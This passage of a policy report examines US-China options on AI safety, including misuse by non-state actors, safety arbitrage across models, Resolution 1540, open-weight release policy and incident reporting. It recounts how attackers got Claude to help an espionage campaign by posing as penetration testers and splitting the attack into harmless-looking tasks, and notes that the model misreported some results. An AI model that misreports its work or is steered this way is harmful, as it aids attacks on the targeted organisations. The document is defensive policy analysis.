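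An American model that Chinese hospitals use through the internet might stop whenever its operator tells it to, which would make it controllable in the sense most safety researchers intend. But its developer or the US government could cut off access at any time, as Washington did for many foreign users of Mythos in June, so a Chinese official worried about dependence on foreign technology would consider the model out of control. A Chinese open-weight model could satisfy that official but not the researchers, since the hospitals could keep running it whatever Washington did, but nobody could recall it if it proved dangerous.

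Xiao Qian's proposals in May included talks on terminology and risk frameworks as well as on evaluation. A glossary could help, but two governments can agree on a definition and still apply it differently. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American and Chinese documents define reliability in much the same way, yet Kimmel includes it among the words that may hide different aims. A described test leaves less room for differing interpretations. The two sides could replace promises of "controllable" AI with a test of whether an agent stops within ten seconds of an order, how often it obeys in 1,000 trials, and whether it still obeys when stopping means failing its task. Both teams could run that test and disagree only about the results. Testing a model will not settle who may switch off a foreign one, which is a question for the trade negotiators.

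## Common safeguards against misuse by non-state actors

US and Chinese officials have both expressed concern about the misuse of AI by non-state actors. In May, Bessent referred to "non-state bad actors". In July, the chair's statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai called for more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks, as Xiao notes. China's account of the September summit went a little further, saying that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). That wording doesn't specify whose misuse it covers, so Beijing could also apply it to US actions.

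Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* lists seven kinds of misuse, including deepfakes, phishing and cheap drones that find their own targets. Proposals from both countries focus most often on cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. These could do the most damage, and focusing on them avoids the topic of false information, where the two governments would soon disagree about which statements are false.

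### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory biology. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants were trained only in laboratory safety and had to work out for themselves which materials to use.

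The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They were much less useful for assembling DNA, because they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because people learn to handle cells by watching others.

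This is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

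The models' safety classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous answers) were switched off, so the result cannot be due to those filters. The models' age is a bigger limitation. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

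Models of the same generation helped novices far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on biology problems that required no laboratory, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the groups were small, with ten people on the written tests and 47 on the programming tasks.

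The two studies suggest that in 2025 a novice's main obstacle was physical skill, which a chatbot teaches badly. Laboratory robots could reduce that obstacle. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology and software, and that one OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that a robot followed to assemble DNA. Evidence on chemical weapons is thinner. The DualChem benchmark measures what models know about chemistry, but not what an untrained person could do with their answers.

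### Criminals who already use AI

For cyberattacks, researchers can study real crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation that used the company's coding tool. It also describes a criminal with only basic programming skills who sold AI-written ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 per cent had used AI to build attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The company concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stood out by how well they organised AI systems to carry out the many steps of an attack, rather than by their technical skill.

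Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the period from December 2025 to August 2026 and adds cases of surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. According to an AP report carried by WDBO, the company said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and that its newest models have stronger safeguards against such requests.

These accounts come from Anthropic, which sees only its own customers and describes only the misuse it catches. It also picked its 2026 cases because they were unusual. The reports are good evidence that criminals use frontier models, but they do not show how much damage those criminals would have done without the models.

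Misuse of AI is best documented in hacking, but agreeing on safeguards there is harder because both governments practise hacking. Agreement is easier on biological weapons, which neither government wants terrorists to have. No published trial has shown that AI makes it much easier for a novice to produce one, so a safeguards agreement on biology would mainly be a precaution against newer models. The two governments would lose little by making the agreement if the danger turned out to be small, and they could not put one in place quickly after an attack.

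### Why the weakest safeguards matter most

Attackers can try several models and use whichever helps, a practice called safety arbitrage. Suppose a strict model gives harmful help in 2 per cent of attempts and a lax one in 60 per cent. An attacker who tries each model once fails only if neither helps. If the two results are independent, the chance of getting help is 1 − (0.98 × 0.40), or 60.8 per cent.

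| Strict model helps | Lax model helps | Attacker gets help from at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 60.8% |
| 1% | 60% | 60.4% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.0% |

Halving the strict model's failures would lower the attacker's chances by less than half a percentage point, while bringing the lax model up to the strict model's current standard would lower them by almost 57 points. These figures assume that the two models fail independently, but in practice a trick that works on one model often works on another. Even if every trick that worked on the strict model also worked on the lax one, improving the lax model would cut the attacker's chances from 60 to 2 per cent, and improving the strict one would not change them. A country with good safeguards therefore has a selfish reason to help its rival improve.

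A patient attacker can get past safeguards that rarely fail. If two models each fail to refuse 2 per cent of harmful requests, someone who makes 50 independent attempts on each has about an 87 per cent chance of getting help at least once. If each developer detects and bans the attacker after five attempts, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. A common standard therefore has to cover how developers detect and ban repeat offenders as well as what their models refuse.

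One country's model can also lower the standard that developers elsewhere set for themselves. Before releasing its model Beam, the American developer Reflection ran a small trial to see whether Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, each using one assigned model. The scoring system's developers had identified 14 things a workable plan would need. The trial involved no laboratory work, although Reflection has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

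Comparing a new model with the available model most helpful to attackers shows a company how much danger its own release adds. But if every developer relies on this comparison, each can honestly report a small increase while the total danger keeps growing. A fixed limit agreed by both countries would prevent this, because developers would have to meet it whatever their competitors had released.

### What an agreement could contain

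The table gives five possible measures, with the people who would carry them out and the means by which the other country could check.

| Measure | Who would carry it out | How the other side would know |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions of high-risk use | Testing and standards bodies would draft them, and both governments would publish them | Each side sorts the same sample requests, and they compare answers |
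| Baseline refusals | Developers, under regulation in China and mostly by voluntary agreement in the United States | It tests the public versions of the models |
| Checks on users of sensitive functions | Developers and the cloud companies that offer their models | It applies for access through test accounts, and independent auditors examine the records |
| Protection of models from theft | Developers, with help from security agencies | It sees little beyond published standards |
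| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA to order, supervised by national regulators | It places test orders that both governments have agreed on |

The two countries need to agree early on what counts as dangerous, because until they do, developers cannot refuse the same requests. Paul Triolo expected the first official talks to settle basic terms such as what a frontier model is, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. High-risk use is harder to define. If the definition covered every question about viruses, it would block vaccine research, but if it covered only requests that mention a weapon, an attacker would leave out the word. The two sides could each sort 100 sample requests and discuss those on which they disagreed. Zhiqun Zhu, a political scientist at Bucknell University, called agreement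 on where and how AI can be used "a tall order" in an interview for *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). He was speaking of security uses in general, and it would be easier to agree on a short list limited to biological and chemical weapons.

Baseline refusals are the easiest safeguard to check, since a foreign government can test a public model without entering a laboratory. If testers make 150 independent attempts to get harmful help and all of them fail, they can be about 95 per cent confident that such attempts succeed less than 2 per cent of the time. This result applies only to the kinds of trick they tried, and only until the developer changes the model. Testers would also look like attackers, so developers would need to know which accounts not to block, without learning enough to give those accounts other special treatment. Because American developers would follow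 the standard voluntarily, US officials could promise only what those developers had already accepted.

Some functions are too useful to refuse to everyone. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital's security team protect its systems, but it can also help a gang attack them. Developers can restrict such functions to users whose identity and purpose they have checked, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos to selected organisations. However, determined users can get around these checks. In April the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale, and Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) linked the accusation to American companies' suspicions about thousands of fake accounts. A criminal group could use fake accounts too. Checks are also difficult across borders, because a Chinese hospital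 might not want to give its staff's personal details to an American company. The Chinese government could vouch for the hospital, but the US government would wonder whether some of the users it vouched for were spies.

That April accusation concerned distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of this, including Moonshot and DeepSeek. A criminal who stole a model's trained parameters would be a more direct danger, since the thief could remove its safeguards. Both governments want to prevent that, but each might like to see its own side obtain the other's best model. When Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards,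 according to Xiao. Leaving theft out of an early agreement would do little harm, because developers already have strong commercial reasons to guard their models, and publishing the details of their security would help thieves.

DNA screening could stop an attacker whichever model they used, even one that refuses nothing. Someone who wants to build a virus from its sequence usually needs to buy pieces of DNA, and the company that makes them can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer. But a buyer can look for a supplier that does not screen, or buy a machine that makes DNA. AI may also weaken screening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert on test tasks that included evading such screening. Suppliers in both countries therefore have to keep improving their methods, and regulators could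 use test orders to check whether they do.

### Doubts about verification and conditions for cooperation

The fullest joint discussion of these measures comes from a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019. In essays published in 2026, one American and two Chinese participants responded to Chan's proposals. His main proposal is a set of common guidelines for releasing models, with shared limits on the help models give with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. He also wants the two countries to share information about attempted misuse and set up emergency contacts. In their interview before the Beijing summit, Hass and Chan discussed non-binding guidelines. Such guidelines would suit a country where testing depends on companies' consent, but a single developer that ignored them could provide the lax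 model in the calculation above.

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's measures but doubts they will be enough. Computers and biological laboratories don't need the large, distinctive buildings that nuclear programmes do, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He sees some promise in screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools and in "societal verification" of what leading scientists are doing. Such verification might reveal a secret national programme, but it would probably miss a novice who gets help from a chatbot.

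O'Hanlon thinks such efforts will work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence. Some of the measures in the table do not require this much agreement. An American tester can check whether a Chinese chatbot refuses to help with a nerve agent, regardless of how the Taiwan dispute develops. His doubts are more persuasive about things outsiders cannot see, such as how well a company guards its models or how a government laboratory uses a version without safeguards.

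Qi Haotian, a member of the Chinese delegation, believes cooperation is achievable if it deals with specific dangerous uses and leaves political values aside, proceeds in small, separate steps so that a failure in one does not end the rest, and does not hold back legitimate development, especially in poorer countries. A common safeguard under which AI models refuse to help with biological weapons would meet all three conditions. Identity checks could fail the third if a university in a developing country could not supply the documents that an American or Chinese company required.

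Qi also argues that the worst dangers come from combinations, such as an AI design tool in a country with weak laboratory oversight and easy access to materials from abroad. This is a good reason to pair refusals with DNA screening. If a model refused nine out of ten dangerous requests and suppliers independently stopped nine out of ten dangerous orders, only one attempt in a hundred would get past both.

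### Nuclear non-proliferation and Resolution 1540

Zheng Lefeng, also from the Chinese delegation, compares the problem to keeping nuclear weapons away from terrorists. He attributes the success of that effort to strict controls on materials and technology, rules that made each government responsible for companies and people on its territory, and a strong consensus among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. He does not think this system can simply be copied for AI, because building a nuclear bomb requires rare material, while capable AI models are cheap, widely sold and have many legitimate uses.

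For the same reason, Zheng considers cooperation between China and the United States necessary but far from sufficient. The arbitrage calculation supports him. If both countries' models helped attackers in only 2 per cent of attempts but a third country released a model that helped in 60 per cent, an attacker who tried all three would succeed 61.6 per cent of the time. This assumes that the third model is as capable as the other two. While the strongest models come from the United States and China, an agreement between them would still keep the best help out of attackers' reach for a time. Zheng wants the two governments to agree on red lines first and then take them to regional and global bodies, including the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

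UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is the closest existing model for the duties Zheng describes. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, with the United States and China both voting in favor. It forbids all states from supporting non-state actors that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw such attempts and control the relevant materials and technology. They report to a committee, which can ask questions and arrange assistance but cannot inspect or punish a country.

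The resolution already covers some misuse of AI. A gang that uses a chatbot to try to make a nerve agent is trying to make a chemical weapon, which both governments must treat as a crime. The United States and China could state jointly that their duty to prevent such weapons includes reasonable safeguards on AI models, and each could describe its safeguards in its reports to the committee. Neither would have to accept inspections or limit its own AI development.

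The resolution has serious weaknesses as a model. It does not cover cyberattacks, where the evidence of misuse is strongest. National reports show which laws a country has, but not whether it enforces them. The resolution's controls also extend to technology on national control lists. If the United States added AI models to its list, China would probably see this as another export control, like those on chips.

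A new resolution on AI would be harder still. Either country could veto it, and Trump has already rejected global AI rules, as EconoTimes reported. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called even a two-country arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A joint statement about duties that both governments already have would avoid both obstacles.

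### When an attacker may work for a government

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Governments often disagree about whether those behind a cyberattack meet that definition. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that had used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as finding flaws, testing stolen passwords and sorting the data it took.

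The group got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing its clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Refusals alone are therefore a weak defence against a skilled attacker. The sustained pattern of activity eventually exposed the group. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

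Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report describes the group's methods at length but not how the company linked the group to the Chinese state. Beijing repeated its usual position that China opposes hacking and acts against it under the law. An agreement on non-state actors could test that position. If the attackers did not work for the Chinese government, they were criminals, and China would have a duty to investigate them. Beijing could reply that it needed evidence, which Anthropic might be unwilling to share with a government it suspected of the attack.

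Other cases are harder to classify. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September 2026 report includes an operation in which Chinese undergraduates produced exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Such students could sell their work to a gang, a private contractor or an intelligence service, and might not know the final buyer. Qi similarly writes that, in AI generally, companies, researchers and individual developers often work between state regulation and non-state use.

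A developer can avoid the problem by judging what users do, whoever they work for. A model that refuses to help break into a power station will refuse both criminal gangs and spies. But such a rule would affect the two countries unequally. American agencies can ask American developers for special access, as the National Security Agency did with Mythos, while Chinese hackers who want the strongest American models have to use the public versions or get in by deception. If China's intelligence services use these models as Anthropic alleges, better safeguards would take a useful tool away from them.

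This gives Beijing a reason to hesitate over cyber safeguards but not biological ones. The two governments could make cooperation easier by starting with safeguards against attacks that earn criminals money but give a state little intelligence, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals.

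## Open-weight models and the limits of a misuse agreement

Most safeguards against misuse work only while the developer runs the model itself, because it can then watch for suspicious requests, ban the people who make them, fix filters that fail and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes an open-weight model can do none of this for the copies that users run on computers it cannot monitor. Those copies still refuse what the developer trained them to refuse, but anyone who has one can train the refusals out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous model persistent and irreversible. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could not recall existing copies, so it would affect only future releases.

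Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Safeguards stopped the leading American models from helping investigate, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

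### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the lag between closed and open models as the time from a closed model's release to the release of an open model that performs as well. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the average lag in general ability at four months in May 2026.

In July, AISI published a separate estimate of how far open models lag in hacking, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse on the network attack, so the four-to-seven-month lag applies to the best open model available. Epoch's newest estimate, from 16 October, puts Z.AI's later model GLM-5.3 six to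 seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the higher estimate does not show that the lag has grown since July.

The table's last column applies each lag to a capability that first appeared in a closed model in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos.

| Measurement | Lag | An open model would match it by |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months | August 2026 |
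| Cyber tasks (AISI, July 2026) | 4–7 months | August–November 2026 |
| Cyber tasks (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months | October–November 2026 |
| Cyber tasks, models of January–September 2025 (AISI) | 6–10 months | October 2026–February 2027 |

The first three dates have passed, but the evidence on whether an open model has matched Mythos is mixed. AISI warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat April's jump, one of the largest it had seen. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 could exploit 41 flaws in software that Chrome uses to run web pages. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average.

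Kimi K3 reached only step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Yet it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, and an attacker needs only one success. If the true success rate is 10 per cent, ten independent runs give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. That rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten runs is consistent with anything from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no active defenders. But repeated attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

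GLM-5.3 has at least some of the capability that made Mythos alarming. Firefox's developers publish their code, so a security fix can become visible before users receive it. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos had built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. The two tests are too different to rank the models. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights in August, less than five months after Mythos was announced.

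Criminal gangs are likely to benefit from open-weight models before lone individuals do. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A gang can rent that hardware. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. If that pattern holds, home computers will be able to run models as capable as the April 2026 frontier by about April 2027.

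### What defenders have to finish before an open model arrives

Defenders have to find the flaws, write and test the fixes, and get users to install them. Mythos has made finding flaws much faster. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to the model, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

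Installing fixes is harder to speed up. Suppose suppliers need 60 days to find the flaws and another 30 to write the fixes, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines install them every 30 days. If a comparable open model appears after six months, users have had about 93 days to install the fixes, and 12 per cent of machines are still vulnerable. If it appears after four months, users have had about 32 days, and 48 per cent of machines are still vulnerable, four times as many.

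Only organisations with access to the closed model can fully use this time. Brookings reports that by July, Anthropic had given about 150 organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos for defensive work. None were Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Chinese defenders therefore depend on Chinese developers for a head start. Without one, they may get a comparable tool on the same day as attackers.

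AISI cautions that the measured cyber lag does not carry over to biological weapons. Defenders also cannot patch human bodies the way they patch software, so they would have to use the lag to prepare measures such as DNA screening and vaccines, which may take much longer.

### Why both countries favour open models

Chinese developers have strong commercial reasons to publish their weights. Webster explains that open release brings them users, investors and talent. It also suits companies that lack the chips to serve many customers while training their next model. Beijing benefits too, because open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut expensive American services.

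Webster does not think Beijing has accepted open release regardless of the risk. In his July speech, Xi called for openness but also for security and control, and the government can stop a release. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to make it do so than dissidents using open models to organise. Some observers expect the government to act once dissidents use the models this way, but he finds this unlikely because the state already watches the platforms that reach large numbers of people.

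American policy has also favoured open models. Brookings notes that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 credited them with "geostrategic value" and promised a supportive environment for them. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly leaves them out (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). In August Axios reported signs that the administration was considering how to regulate them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that Washington should make safer American open models a national priority to keep China from controlling the global supply. Ordinary businesses might adopt such models, but an attacker could still choose a Chinese model or retrain an American one.

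### Claims about attacks and copying

Security companies have linked open models to real attacks. In October 2026, CrowdStrike researchers said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). In August, researchers at Dream found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios' account of that attack does not identify the model the agents used, so it is weak evidence about Chinese models.

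These cases show that attackers use open models, but not that they use open models more than closed ones. Anthropic can count the accounts it bans, but there is no way to count the private copies of DeepSeek's model that criminals run. Investigators learn of such use only when an attack leaves traces, so the known cases probably understate it.

The second accusation is that Chinese developers copy American models by distillation, training on the stronger models' answers and sometimes their reasoning. Developers often distill their own models, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

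The best evidence is probably in the American companies' own records. Anthropic said in October that industrial-scale attempts had targeted Claude's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). The company can see patterns in accounts and requests that outsiders cannot, but it has a commercial interest in the accusation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models. Z.AI did not respond to a request for comment. Similar performance or answers would not prove this, because a model can also learn from American models' answers that users have posted online.

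China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) rejects the accusation. It refers to "so-called" distillation and says Washington politicises technology and uses "fabricated grounds" to sanction Chinese companies. This denial does little to establish how a private company trained its model. Investigators would need the American companies' logs and the Chinese developers' training data to resolve the dispute.

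By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation. Later that month the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. According to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), the stated reasons included supply-chain and data-security risks.

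If copying explains much of China's progress, preventing it would lengthen the lag and give defenders more time. Anthropic has already made it harder for users to extract Claude's reasoning. But each month defenders gained would also add a month to the American lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that several people in Washington wanted measures against distillation in order to extend that lead. Beijing would therefore have good reason to treat a proposal on distillation as a competitive move, even if it came from someone worried about terrorists.

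### Options for safer open models

Governments and developers could test models before the weights are published. Early testing matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot correct a mistake after release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The American and British institutes reported on 23 July that the model's safeguards had not prevented offensive cyber operations, but neither could stop the release, and Moonshot published the weights.

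A Chinese developer might agree to joint tests before release if an American developer of open models did the same. The tests would reveal little about either model that the other country could not soon learn by downloading it.

Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but cannot remove all risk. Filtering training data is likely to work better for biology than for hacking. A model can be useful to most customers without detailed information about dangerous viruses, but a model that can repair software will also be able to find many of its weaknesses.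 Developers can also have commercial reasons to strengthen cyber abilities, as when Z.AI specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws.

Z.AI instead staged its release of GLM-5.3, announcing the model on 14 August, giving it to selected security partners in controlled environments and delaying the weights for two weeks. The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in both countries. Two weeks is little time to repair them. If half of the machines still vulnerable install fixes every 30 days, 72 per cent of machines remain vulnerable after 14 days and 12.5 per cent after 90 days, even if every fix is ready on the first day. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most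 capable hacking models. A developer that waited three months on its own could lose customers to a competitor, so a common delay would be easier to sustain.

A stricter rule would bar developers from releasing the weights of models above a certain level of capability. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

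China may now be moving towards such a rule. On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry cited the risk that non-state actors would attack critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export a model's weights if it passed any one of three thresholds:

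- at least 10²⁶ calculations during training, about five times the estimate for the largest Chinese models
- at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had reached by October
- a place in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or use

These thresholds are poor measures of danger. No Z.AI model has two trillion parameters, so a model like GLM-5.3 would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten or fell under the draft's separate cyber rules. Those rules would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Rankings are also relative, so the eleventh-best model of 2027 may be more dangerous than the best of 2026. A fixed test would avoid this problem. For example, the rules could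 require a licence for any model that completes a simulated network attack in more than a set share of runs.

China's draft AI export controls might not slow open releases much. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for open-source exports. If approval is automatic, the draft will give the government a record of releases but no way to stop dangerous ones. Shivam (2026) reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. The draft's purpose is also mixed. Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards hacking ability in AI as a strategic asset.

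Faster software repair requires no limits on anyone's models, and it protects against attackers whichever model they use. Suppliers could deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and operators could install updates automatically where a failed update would not endanger anyone. Suppliers can also limit what they reveal about flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly. But when the code is public, attackers can use the fix itself as a guide, as Epoch's test showed. Faster repair also does little for old hospital equipment whose maker no longer supplies updates.

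### Whether open models belong in the talks

Writing for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the United States should not use the talks to press China to restrict open models. Almost all of China's models are open, so Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. Washington would also be asking for a restriction that it does not impose at home. They also reject trading better chips for limits on China's open models. They would still let technical experts discuss how to make open models more secure, since neither country has solved that problem.

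The case for including release policy is based on safety arbitrage. If developers in both countries agree to refuse dangerous requests and check their users, but the agreement leaves out open-weight models, an attacker can avoid all of these measures by downloading the best open model. On current figures for hacking, the agreement would delay attackers' access to each new capability by only four to seven months. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair software.

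This seriously limits what Bessent's protocol could achieve, but it has become easier to discuss since MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July. Beijing has since proposed its own controls on weights, partly to stop non-state actors, and several Chinese developers have held back weights or reduced their models' hacking ability. If American officials now asked when a model becomes too dangerous to publish, they would be asking about a policy China is already considering. A demand for a ban would still meet the objections published by Brookings, and a ban would achieve little if a capable developer in a third country ignored it.

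The two governments could start by describing which test results would lead each of them to delay or prevent a model's release, and how long each would allow for fixes. Neither would have to make its policy depend on the other's. The United States would first need to settle its own policy, because its testing framework reportedly does not cover open models.

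## Exchanging misuse reports and warning each other of incidents

Neither government can recall a model once it is published, but each can tell the other how attackers are using it. Routine reports describe attempted misuse after the event so that developers can improve their safeguards. Officials can take weeks to remove anything secret from these reports before sending them. Urgent warnings concern an incident that is still spreading, or that the other government might mistake for an attack, and they have to arrive within hours. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is for urgent warnings. The two governments have announced nothing similar for routine reports. Kimmel suggests that a working group start with low-cost information sharing, including direct conversations about the incidents each government has seen and what it learned from them.

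### Routine reports of attempted misuse

The spread of ARTEX, a hacking tool written by a Chinese engineer, shows what routine reports could add to public alerts. A user types in a goal, and AI agents carry out the break-in with little further help. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with both American and Chinese ones. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an FBI alert of 13 November, which said that attackers had used the tool since at least August against banks, health care providers and many other organisations, and that it let people with little technical skill run complex operations. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' systems. They were cheap and capable, and had no visible guardrails when a user presented an attack as penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

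DeepSeek can read the public alert, but a confidential report could add the exact wording of the requests and the accounts that sent them. If the attackers used DeepSeek's online service, the company could close those accounts. If they ran their own copies, DeepSeek could only use the wording to train later models. Amazon also recorded attackers stealing the keys that give paying customers access to AI models, then using those keys to run AI that searched for more keys. Only the company that issued a key can cancel it, so American and Chinese developers would both benefit from lists of stolen keys.

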